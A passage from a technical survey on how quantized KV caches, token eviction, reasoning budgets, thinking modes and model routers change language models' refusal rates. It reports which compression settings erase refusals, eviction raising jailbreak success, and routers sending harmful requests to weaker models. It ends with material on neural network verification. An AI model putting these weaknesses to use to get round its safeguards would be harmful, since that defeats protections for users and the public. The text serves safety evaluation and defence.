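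The formats differ in how they space their values. The simulation divided the range into 255 equal steps. Both vLLM formats are floating-point (FP8), so their values are close together near zero and farther apart away from it. Between 64 and 128, e5m2 can store only 64, 80, 96 and 112, while e4m3 can store twice as many values. A safety report that describes a variant only as having an "8-bit cache" therefore omits the number format, which changed Qwen's refusal rate by 24 points. Xu and colleagues ran this test only on Qwen, the model most sensitive to cache compression in their simulations, so the effect on other models may be much smaller.

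### How one large channel can erase a small one

Each key or value is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. A few outlier channels have a much wider range than the rest. Suppose the numbers in a layer run from −50 to 50 and all share one scale. Four bits divide that range into 15 steps of 100/15 = 6.67. In a channel that runs only from −1 to 1, every number then rounds to 0, which erases the channel's information. If that channel has its own scale, the steps are 2/15 = 0.13 and rounding changes each number by at most 0.07.

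Xu and colleagues turn this into a formula. The average squared rounding error is the square of the step divided by 12, and the step is proportional to the range. A channel with range r that gets its own scale, instead of sharing one with range R, therefore reduces its squared error by the fraction

1 − (r/R)²

For the small channel, the reduction is 1 − (2/100)² = 99.96%. For an outlier channel with a range of 95, it is 1 − (95/100)² = 9.75%, so a separate scale hardly helps there. The formula assumes that a channel spans several steps, which the small one does not. If the small channel's numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the true reduction is about 99.6%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

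The formula concerns rounding errors, but a developer needs to know about refusals. Xu and colleagues therefore define Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) by counting flips. They measure it in the critical layer, the one that causes the most flips when it alone is compressed:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale for each channel) / (flip rate with one scale for the layer)

In Qwen2.5-7B the critical layer is the first, layer 0. Compressing it to 3 bits with one scale flipped 33 of 48 refusals, and separate scales reduced this to 15, so PCR is 1 − 15/33 = 54.5%. The measure leads to three explanations for lost refusals:

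- Outlier-crushes-safety: refusal depends on small channels that share a scale with much larger ones. Separate scales restore them, so PCR is high.
- Outlier-as-safety: refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. Separate scales change little, so PCR is low and these channels need more bits.
- Multi-layer dilution: refusal depends on many layers, each of which loses a little, so repairing one layer is not enough.

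Yi-1.5-9B fits multi-layer dilution, since compressing a single layer flipped more than 10% of refusals for 33 of its 48 layers. No model had a PCR below 30%, the limit for outlier-as-safety, so that explanation remains a prediction. Qwen seems to be a mixture. Rounding only the 5% of layer 0's channels with the largest values flipped 16.1% of its AdvBench refusals, and rounding only the other 95% flipped 75.1%. Rounding a random 5% flipped none, which is good evidence that the choice of channels matters.

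Xu and colleagues found that compressing only Qwen's keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of its refusals, while compressing only the values to 4 bits flipped 0.6%. A model uses keys to determine how much attention each earlier token gets, so an error in a key can direct attention to the wrong part of the conversation.

Xu and colleagues also claim that the signals behind refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the model's internal activity as a whole. If those signals carry 1% of the average energy per dimension, and rounding noise is the same everywhere, their signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times lower than average. This would explain why perplexity can stay flat while refusals disappear. But they assume the low energy because it would account for their results, not because they measured it.

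### Diagnosing a model and choosing a remedy

Xu and colleagues' procedure needs no retraining and has four steps:

1. Compress one layer at a time to the planned number of bits, keep the others at 16, and count flips on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the most flips is the critical layer.
2. Count the layers that flip more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals on their own. Four or more above 20% suggest multi-layer dilution.
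3. Calculate PCR in the critical layer, using at least 20 prompts, and add prompts if the result is too uncertain to select a remedy.
4. Choose the remedy from the table below.

"Group-64" means that every 64 neighbouring channels share a scale, a compromise between one scale for everything and one for each channel.

| PCR | Up to three layers above 20% | Four or more layers above 20% |
|---|---|---|
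| Below 30% | Critical layers at 16 bits | Critical layers at 16 bits |
| 30–70% | Critical layer at 16 bits, Group-64 for the rest | Top three layers at 16 bits, Group-64 for the rest |
| Above 70% | Group-64 throughout | Top three or four layers at 16 bits, Group-64 for the rest |

Xu and colleagues then applied a remedy to each model at a precision where it had stopped refusing some requests. Recovery is the share of flips that the remedy prevented.

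| Model | Cache bits | Remedy | ConditionalFlip, before → after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | Layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | Group-64 | 91.8% → 2.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Group-64 | 46.2% → 2.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Group-64 | 51.6% → 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | Layers 0 to 14 at 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% | 84.2% |
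| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Group-64 | 19.9% → 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Group-64 | 10.2% → 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Group-64 | 15.2% → 7.3% | 52.0% |

These are large improvements, and Group-64 also recovered 97.2% in OLMo 2 7B, a model not used to design the procedure. Mistral-7B's refusal rate had barely fallen, however, so its recovery mainly means closer agreement with the original.

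The remedies are more reliable than the table for choosing between them. For Qwen, the table's remedy is to keep layer 0 at 16 bits and use Group-64 elsewhere, but Xu and colleagues chose to keep both layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits after trying different combinations. The table's remedy also depends on the prompts used. On AdvBench, Qwen's PCR was 74.2% instead of 54.5%, and only two layers flipped more than 20% of refusals. The remedy in the table would then be Group-64 for every layer, which left Qwen with a ConditionalFlip of 88.2%.

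Small samples add to the problem. Gemma's PCR of 100% comes from three flipped prompts. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 20 AdvBench prompts for Mistral-7B, the middle 90% of its PCR values ranged from 0% to 100%. PCR also failed to predict how well DeepSeek-7B would respond to KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own scale. DeepSeek's PCR was 87.5%, but at 2 bits KIVI recovered only 22.1% of the model's lost refusals.

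Protecting more layers doesn't always help either. With layers 0 to 2 at 16 bits, Qwen's ConditionalFlip was 0.6%, but also keeping layer 3 at 16 bits raised it to 5.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that a compressed layer works poorly with unusually precise input from the layer before it. A developer therefore has to test the repaired cache rather than assume it is at least as safe as one with fewer protected layers.

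The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of computing time on a graphics processor. The remedies added less than 1% to Qwen's response time, although that test ran one request at a time, unlike a busy server. The memory costs are higher than they look. Xu and colleagues put them at 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi-3.5-mini, but these figures are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits. A 16-bit layer takes up four times as much memory as a 4-bit one, so Qwen's cache grows by about 21%:

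(2 × 16 + 26 × 4) / (28 × 4) = 1.21

That is still worthwhile for Qwen. By the same calculation, Phi's cache triples in size, to an average of 9.1 bits per number. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and Phi lost only 0.6% of its refusals with one in the simulations. Xu and colleagues give the overhead of Group-64 as about 3%, which is consistent with measuring it against a 16-bit cache. If every group stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each token, the overhead is 12.5% of the data in a 4-bit cache and 25% in a 2-bit one.

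### Damaged replies and automated judges

When compression badly damages a model, its replies may be neither clear refusals nor clear answers, but WildGuard still labels each one as a refusal or an answer. By its labels, Qwen with a 4-bit cache refused 10.0% of AdvBench's harmful requests and 97.2% of 250 harmless prompts, which a working model would be unlikely to do. The compressed model also met all the conditions in only 16.6% of a set of formatting tasks, down from 69.5% before compression. The ConditionalFlip of 90.3% shows that this variant is unfit for use, but it is probably not a reliable measure of how often the variant would give usable help with a crime.

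Garbled text can also make a model look safer. In Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits, compressing only the keys flipped 18 refusals, while compressing both keys and values flipped eight. Xu and colleagues examined the 16 prompts that flipped under keys-only compression but not when both were compressed. With only the keys compressed, the replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters. With the values compressed too, they averaged 76 characters of mostly garbled text, which WildGuard labelled as refusals.

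Two people checked WildGuard by labelling 200 replies from four models. They agreed with each other on 95% of them, and WildGuard matched their final labels on 94%. Errors at this rate can't explain Gemma's or DeepSeek's losses, but they could account for part of a ConditionalFlip of a few per cent. Xu and colleagues also report flip rates based on human labels, such as 15.5% for Mistral-7B instead of 15.2%. These rates give less support than they seem to, because most of the labels behind them must still be WildGuard's. Mistral-7B's 15.5%, for example, is 51 flips among 328 refusals, far more prompts than the two people could have checked for one model.

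Most of the experiments simulated a compressed cache by rounding each number and converting it back to 16 bits. This isolates the effect of rounding from differences between programs. In a small check with real low-precision storage, Qwen lost one of 19 refusals with 8-bit integers and all 19 at 4 bits. The 8-bit loss was on the same prompt as in the simulation. The simulation therefore seems sound for integer formats in this model. It was a poor guide to the FP8 formats in vLLM, which a developer would have to test directly.

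Long conversations need the most server memory, but the main tests used single short prompts. When Xu and colleagues added 512 to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before each request, the losses didn't grow steadily with length. Qwen's ConditionalFlip stayed between 91% and 100%, and Mistral's ranged from 1.5% to 13.8%. Conversations of 100,000 tokens remain untested.

### Deleting tokens from the cache

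No independent group appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' experiments. The closest related studies deal with eviction, in which a server deletes the cached keys and values of some tokens instead of storing all of them less precisely. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that one eviction method, FastKV, raised the average success rate of jailbreak attacks from 29.9% to 63.2%. The increase appeared with ten random seeds and two kinds of attack. The paper's proposed fix also does not change the weights. It changes the scores the server uses to choose which tokens to keep.

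Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* that an apparent loss of refusals can be just a change in wording. They gave 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each preceded by safety instructions and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. They then deleted most of the cache, keeping the first four tokens and the last 30%, and scored the replies in two ways.

| Measure | Full cache | After eviction |
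|---|---|---|
| Refusals found by keywords | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals according to a judge model | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 mathematics and logic questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A person reviewed the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the judge model on 53. Most were refusals without a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". An operator who tracked refusals by keyword would have seen an apparent sudden drop in safety while the model was still refusing. For Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights, the refusal rate measured by keyword fell from 96% to 39%, while the rate measured by the judge model stayed at 100%.

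Losing the safety instructions doesn't explain the change in wording. When Chen and colleagues left them out from the start, eviction still lowered the keyword count by 20 points. Keeping the first 64 tokens instead of four raised the count after eviction only from 80.5% to 87.5%. The length of the text mattered more. Eviction didn't change the count without filler, and lowered it by 3 points with 512 tokens of filler, which could be chance. SnapKV, an eviction method that keeps the tokens receiving the most attention, caused no drop even with the full 2,048 tokens of filler.

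On 200 prompts from HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, the refusal rate measured by the judge model also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%. This was the only statistically significant drop in nine such comparisons (p = 0.035), and one such result in nine could easily arise by chance. Chen and colleagues used plain requests, whereas *AnchorKV* used jailbreaks, so their stable refusal rates don't rule out the increase that *AnchorKV* reports.

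## Experiments on token budgets and model routers

A selector can also save energy or time without compressing anything. It can create a variant by allowing the model fewer tokens or by sending the request to another model.

A router reads each request and picks a model for it, usually to save money on easy requests. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), commercial products such as OpenAI's GPT-5 already use routers, and some newer routers also take a server's queue and cache use into account.

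### Shorter reasoning at lower precision

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, reduced precision and reasoning length together. They started with two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, that could already reason for a requested number of tokens. Earlier training had covered only mathematics and science, so they trained both models further on safety examples. Each example ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, up to 4,000. The reward combined a safety score with a penalty for missing the requested length.

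They then made 8-bit and 4-bit copies with GPTQ and tested every version on 60 jailbreak prompts, with reasoning budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens. At 512 tokens, the share of safe replies fell from 40% (24 prompts) at 16 bits to 10% (six prompts) at 4 bits, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The 8-bit copies lost 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four prompts, which could easily be chance. Longer reasoning made replies safer at every precision.

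Even at 16 bits, the model gave unsafe replies to 36 of the 60 prompts at the shortest length, so it would have been a poor reference model for a product. Llama Guard 3 scored the replies in both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to produce replies that it scores well.

Balaji and colleagues argue that a quantized model can make up for its loss because it writes faster and can therefore reason for longer in the same time. They compare two versions of the smaller model:

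| Version | Reasoning tokens | Tokens per second | Reasoning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,024 | 71.6 | 14.9 s |
| 8-bit | 2,048 | 107.3 | 19.1 s |

The 8-bit version's safety score was 1.4 points lower, which the paper describes as similar safety for a similar amount of computing. But it took 28% longer and was still slightly less safe, so a device short of time would do better with the 16-bit version. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss, which could help a device that lacks memory but has time to spare. If the selector on a phone with a nearly empty battery lowers precision and shortens reasoning at once, however, it moves towards the combination with the lowest score in this test.

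### A router that chooses the model and the budget

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested far more combinations in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*. Their benchmark, SCRouterBench, contains 38,869 queries. About half are ordinary tasks, such as mathematics problems, which they scored for usefulness. The others are security queries, such as harmful requests and attempts to extract private information. They ran every query on 12 models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, at 12 token budgets each. For eleven budgets, they told the model how many tokens it had, from 10 to 4,000. For the twelfth, they gave no instruction but stopped the model at 4,000 tokens.

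For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model, usefulness rose from 10.4% at the smallest budget to 79.4% at about 4,000 tokens. Its security score was highest with a budget of 120 tokens, where usefulness was 40.5%. The best model also depended on the goal. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco developed for security work, ranked first of the 12 models for security and ninth for usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for usefulness and ninth for security. A router that selects only for usefulness will therefore often pick a model and budget with weaker security.

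Zhang and colleagues built a router, SCRouter, that predicts the two qualities separately. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier estimates w, the probability that the query is a security query.
2. For each of the 144 combinations of model and budget, the router predicts the cost and π, the probability that the model finishes its answer within the budget.
3. It predicts usefulness and security separately, each as π × F + (1 − π) × T. F is the expected score of a finished answer and T that of an unfinished one.
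4. It picks the combination with the highest value of

(1 − μ) × [(1 − w) × usefulness + w × security] − μ × cost

The operator sets μ between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on saving money.

The third step matters because an unfinished solution to a mathematics problem is rarely useful, while an unfinished refusal is usually still safe. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of finishing. A mathematics answer with F = 0.8 and T = 0 then has an expected score of 0.24, while a reply to a harmful request with F = 0.9 and T = 0.8 has an expected score of 0.83.

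Three invented options show how the formula works.

| Option (invented) | Usefulness | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 4,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Large model, 120 tokens | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Small model, 120 tokens | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

With μ = 0.2, an ordinary question (w = 0.05) goes to the large model with 4,000 tokens, which scores 0.53, against 0.32 and 0.25 for the other two options. A harmful request (w = 0.95) goes to the large model with 120 tokens, which scores 0.68. But if the classifier misclassifies the harmful request as ordinary and sets w to 0.1, the request gets 4,000 tokens and the lowest security of the three options.

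Even when the classifier correctly recognizes a harmful request, the router sends it to the small model if the operator raises μ above about 0.71 to save money. Security then falls from 0.90 to 0.70. A required minimum for security would prevent this switch, as with the weighted score for variants A, B and C.

### How SCRouter compares with ordinary routers

Zhang and colleagues compare routers by Oracle Gap Recovery, averaged over a range of costs. A score of 0 means a router did only as well as random choice at the same cost, 100 means it always matched the best choice in hindsight, and a negative score means it did worse than random choice. The table shows results for the largest version of SCRouter and five of the routers they compared it with. "Unseen" means the queries came from sources the routers had not trained on.

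| Router | What it chooses | Usefulness | Security | Security, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter-L | Model and budget | 52.9 | 72.0 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | Model and budget | 49.4 | 39.1 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear) | Model and budget | 44.9 | 27.4 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | Model | 39.0 | 38.8 | 1.2 |
| CARROT-Linear | Model | 34.8 | 30.4 | −9.1 |
| MIRT | Model | 32.4 | 17.6 | −15.4 |

SCRouter was only slightly better than R2-Router at finding useful answers, but much better at finding secure ones. Its separate predictions seem to matter most. When Zhang and colleagues merged them into one, SCRouter's overall score fell from 60.9 to 49.9, close to R2-Router's 48.0. Having more options doesn't explain the security gain, because R2-Router chose among the same 144 combinations and did hardly better on security than CARROT-KNN, which chose among 12 models.

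SCRouter's own security score also fell on unseen sources. Its classifier recognized 99.6% of security queries from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from unseen sources, so it treated about a quarter of the latter as ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues describe the router as "not a safety guarantee".

These scores compare each router with choices made at random and in hindsight, so they don't show whether a developer needs a router for security. A developer could send every request to one safe model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, examined this alternative using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They trained a router on some categories of harm and tested it on others.

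| Method | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Router | 8.2% |
| Best single model on the training categories | 11.3% |
| Best single model on the test categories, chosen afterwards | 0% |

The router did worse than the model in the bottom row, but nobody could have known in advance to choose that model. The router was about 3 points better than the single model a developer could have chosen. With smaller selections of models, the gain was often zero because the router usually sent every request to that model. Using a single safe model also has a drawback, since the model with the fewest harmful replies refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

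### Why the two studies disagree about length

Larger token budgets made Balaji and colleagues' models safer, but Qwen3-Coder-30B was most secure with a very small one. The models used the extra tokens differently. Balaji and colleagues trained their models to reason before answering and rewarded them when the result was safe. Qwen3-Coder is an instruction model that answers directly, so a larger budget mostly lengthens its answer, leaving more room for harmful detail.

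The tasks differed as well. Balaji and colleagues used only jailbreak prompts, whereas harmful and cyberattack requests made up 29% of the security queries in SCRouterBench. Many of the others test whether a reply leaks personal information, contains a string that an attacker wants or includes toxic language. A short reply has fewer chances to fail such a test, even if the model hasn't detected any danger.

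The way researchers score unfinished answers can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues gave a reply no points if it contained no visible final answer, which penalizes a reasoning model that uses up its budget on thinking. A partial answer kept whatever score it earned. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, had to deal with the same problem when they tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 1,200 harmful prompts. It gave a final answer to only 63.8% of them, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. Three scoring rules give very different failure rates for the same replies:

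| Treatment of missing answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 11.7% |
| Leave them out | 18.3% |
| Count them as failures | 48% |

Latif and colleagues excluded missing answers because they are not refusals. Counting them as safe would tend to make shorter budgets look safer simply because the model finishes fewer answers. A safety report on a variant with a small budget therefore needs to give the share of missing answers separately.

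For some models, the exact length of the reasoning may matter little. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models. For each prompt, they generated eight lines of reasoning, cut each off at different points and had the model write eight final replies from every cut. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the replies from one cut nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of replies that refuse. This equals 1 for an even split and about 0.2 for a 95-to-5 split, and its average was already below 0.2 at that point.

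If other models behave the same way, halving a long budget would change few refusals, but removing the reasoning could change more. Balaji and colleagues' models may have behaved differently because their training linked safety to a requested length. A developer cannot determine from either study which budget is safe for another model.

### Fast and slow thinking modes

Some models can use the same weights either to reason at length before answering or to answer directly. When energy is limited, a selector would choose the direct mode. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in both modes, keeping the precision and token limit the same in both for each model size. The table gives the share of final answers that a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated unsafe.

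| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking increased the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes, although the increase for the 8B model narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0535). At least 98% of replies in the thinking mode contained a final answer, so missing answers explain little of the difference. When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful content in the reasoning, the increases were larger (5.2 to 13.4 points) and all significant.

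*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* also compares the two modes and separates the final answer from the reasoning. The table gives unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse.

| Model | Fast mode | Slow mode, final answer only | Slow mode, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
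| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

On average, the slow mode was 7 points less safe if unsafe reasoning counts, but only 1.5 points less safe if it doesn't. The larger figure applies to apps that show users the reasoning and to open models, whose users can always read it. Both averages combine opposite effects, since all three Qwen models gave more unsafe answers in the slow mode while GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer.

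Ri and colleagues found a similar split and also tested harmless requests. They generated 32 replies per prompt in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals. The majority result was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. None of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

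For the Qwen models, the mode that saves energy was usually the safer one. A developer who tested only the fast mode could release an assistant that became less safe when the user plugged in the phone. GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-OSS-20B would instead become less safe when the battery ran low. The description of a variant should therefore include its mode as well as its token budget.

Turning thinking off also doesn't remove it completely. In tests of existing models, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that the direct mode behaved like a weaker form of thinking, with some of the long reasoning still appearing in the answers. The differences between the two modes may therefore understate the effect of a device preventing the model from reasoning at all.

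### Harmful requests that go to the weaker model

Ordinary routers choose between models by how difficult a request seems, and a harmful request can seem easy. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave 50 harmful requests to three open routers. Each router chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, which answered none of these requests in their plain form, and a weak model, Mistral-7B, which answered all of them. The last column of the table shows how many of the 50 requests would get harmful answers, calculated from those rates.

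| Router | Sent to the strong model | Harmful answers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4% | 48 |
| BERT | 8% | 46 |
| Causal LLM | 48% | 26 |
| Random choice | 50% | 25 |

All three routers did worse than a coin toss, and the first two sent nearly every harmful request to the model that would answer it. Those two also sent all or almost all simple programming and mathematics questions to GPT-4o, although Mistral-7B could have handled them. They seem to have judged requests mainly by topic.

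Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data led the routers to send harmful requests to the weak model, because most of the harmful requests sent there closely resembled training examples. Much of that data came from people who compared two models' answers and voted for the better one. If voters preferred an answer to a refusal, the routers could have learned that the less careful model was good enough for such requests. Kassem and colleagues did not test this explanation.

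They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon. The one choosing between two Llama 3 models sent 69.3% of the harmful requests to the larger model, while the one choosing between two Claude models sent only 10% to the stronger model. These figures don't measure how often the models answered the requests. The second router would be harmless if the smaller model refused reliably, and a small model can be the safest one available, as Foundation-Sec-8B was in SCRouterBench. Amazon may also have changed both routers since 2025.

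People can also deliberately influence which model a router chooses, according to *RerouteGuard* (2026). A developer therefore can't assume a weak model is safe just because it normally receives little traffic or only harmless questions.

### Models from the same family

A developer might hope to avoid some of this testing by routing only between models from one company, such as a large and a small Qwen. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) provide some support for this in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They compared 21 open models on four test sets and found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them. On ToxiGen, a test set about hateful statements, three generations of Qwen refused between 2.7% and 3.3% of harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one model is "reasonably representative" of others with the same kind of safety training.

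The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Their statistical test compared three generations of Qwen with three of Llama, and the difference between the families was not significant (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful answers). They say Llama's refusal rate rose from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 8.6% in Llama 3.1, but it was 17.1% in Llama 3, the generation in between.

Harmful answers also varied within families. These are the rates on the harmful prompts of OR-Bench, another of the four test sets:

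| Family | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2 7B: 0.0% | Llama 3.3 70B: 4.4% |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.2% | Qwen1.5-7B: 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 32B: 15.7% | 7B: 29.7% |

All three differences are larger than the margins of error. With a permitted margin of 2 percentage points, each family would fail if the safer model were the reference. The two DeepSeek models resemble each other more than they resemble the Llama models, but both have a high rate of harmful answers. Latif and colleagues found an even wider range within one generation. The 0.6B version of Qwen3 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as the 4B version with thinking off.

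The rates also depend on which model judges the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, whose results correlated closely for refusals of harmless prompts (0.99) but much less for harmful answers (0.36). On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

Their comparison covers models of different generations and sizes, not compressed copies of one model or the same model run on shorter token budgets. It can suggest which untested model is a more promising fallback, but that model still needs its own test. It is not evidence that safeguards hold in a system that mixes models from several companies, like the phone in the opening example.

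## Proofs that carry over from one variant to another

The audits and experiments described so far tested samples of inputs, so they can't rule out failures on untested inputs. For small neural networks, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region. Much of this research uses MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. A region might contain every image that differs from one picture of a 7 by at most 4 grey levels per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the property might be that the network still recognizes a 7. Each pixel can take at least five values, so the region contains more than 10⁵⁰⁰ images.

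Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, write the verifier's task as a formula. For a network f, a region P and a property Q, the verifier has to show that

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

It does this by searching for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. Showing that none exists proves the property, and finding one disproves it. If it runs out of time, the question stays open.

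Most units in these networks use a function called ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the verifier assumes which units are on (positive) and which are off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a computer can solve those quickly. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers save work by replacing a unit with simple upper and lower limits that enclose its behaviour. If the property holds for everything within the limits, it also holds for the network. Otherwise, the verifier splits a unit into an on case and an off case and tries again.

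### Why a quantized copy needs its own proof

A proof about a network depends on its weights, and quantization changes nearly all of them. Even a copy with the same weights can behave differently, because a device that uses numbers with few digits also rounds the results of each layer. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) illustrates this with a tiny network whose weights need no rounding. The network calculates one of its outputs in three steps, starting here from an input of 1.5. With one binary digit after the point, the device can store only multiples of 0.5. With two digits it can store multiples of 0.25, and with three, multiples of 0.125. It rounds everything else towards zero.

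| Step | Exact | 3 digits | 2 digits | 1 digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the input by 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Subtract the result from 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose the network assigns class A when this output is above 0.3 and class B otherwise. The exact network and the three-digit and one-digit copies assign A, but the two-digit copy assigns B. Testing only the highest and lowest precision would miss the failure at two digits.

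A network is robust around an input if no change of the permitted size alters its decision. Giacobbe and colleagues show that robustness at one precision doesn't imply robustness at another, whether higher or lower, and that proving the exact network robust doesn't prove that any quantized copy is. A copy can also be robust where the exact network is not, so a counterexample for one may not apply to the other.

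They also built a verifier that reproduces a device's integer arithmetic bit by bit and used it on an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, at 6 to 10 bits. It found every attack within 16 hours, with a median time of 3 hours and 41 minutes. Reluplex, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic, sometimes gave wrong results for the quantized copies, and did so more often at lower bit counts. The classifier needed more bits to be acceptably robust than its accuracy suggested.

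### The transfer rule

A developer can sometimes extend a proof to another variant without repeating it, by using the certified margin. This is a proven lower bound on how far the correct output's score exceeds every other score across the region of inputs the proof covers. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin at a single input as the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust over the region if the smallest margin there is above zero.

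Suppose the certified margin is m, and no output of the copy differs from the reference model's by more than t anywhere in the region. In the worst case, the correct score falls by t while a rival's score rises by t:

copy's correct score ≥ reference's correct score − t

copy's rival score ≤ reference's rival score + t

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

copy's margin ≥ m − 2t

The proof therefore carries over whenever t is less than half of m. With a certified margin of 0.8 and t = 0.3, the copy keeps a margin of at least 0.2. With t = 0.45, the rule guarantees only −0.1, so the copy could choose wrongly. For example, if the reference gives the correct class 3.0 and a rival 2.2, the copy might give them 2.55 and 2.65. But if both scores fall by 0.45, the margin is still 0.8. Bounding the change in the difference between the two scores would be more useful here than bounding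 the change in each score separately.

Each variant in a family has its own t. The table applies the rule to four invented variants of a reference model whose certified margin is 0.8.

| Variant (invented) | t | Guaranteed margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.70 | Proof carries over |
| 6-bit | 0.15 | 0.50 | Proof carries over |
| 4-bit | 0.30 | 0.20 | Proof carries over |
| 3-bit | 0.45 | None | Open |

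The proof for the reference model takes a lot of compute, but here it also covers three other variants. The developer has to verify the 3-bit variant separately or stop the selector from picking it. The proof covers the whole family if t is below 0.4 for every reachable variant.

Bounds between neighbouring variants add up. If the 8-bit variant differs from the reference by at most 0.05, and the 4-bit variant differs from the 8-bit one by at most 0.28, the 4-bit variant differs from the reference by at most 0.33. Comparing each variant directly with the reference can guarantee a larger margin, in this case 0.20 instead of 0.14. The sum matters most for a system that replaces layers one at a time. If each replacement can change the outputs by up to 0.02, the rule covers at most 19 replacements.

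For a controller with a single output, such as a steering angle, t counts only once. If the reference model's angle is always within 1 degree of the correct one and the copy's is within 0.3 degrees of the reference model's, the copy's error is at most 1.3 degrees. In both cases, the proof and the bound t must cover the same region. Measuring t on a sample of images isn't enough, because the difference could be larger on an image outside the sample.

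Researchers have developed several ways to find t or settle the cases the rule leaves open. The last column of the table gives the size of the largest network in one study of each method, and other studies may have used larger ones. The figure for reusing an old proof comes from MUC-G4.

| Method | What it establishes if it succeeds | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the copy directly | The copy has the property | 1,024 |
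| Bound the difference | A value of t for the whole region | 10,240 |
| Reuse parts of an old proof | The copy has the property, often in less time | 300 |
| Certify a probability | The difference stays within a limit for a stated share of the region | 10,240 |

### Verifying the copy directly

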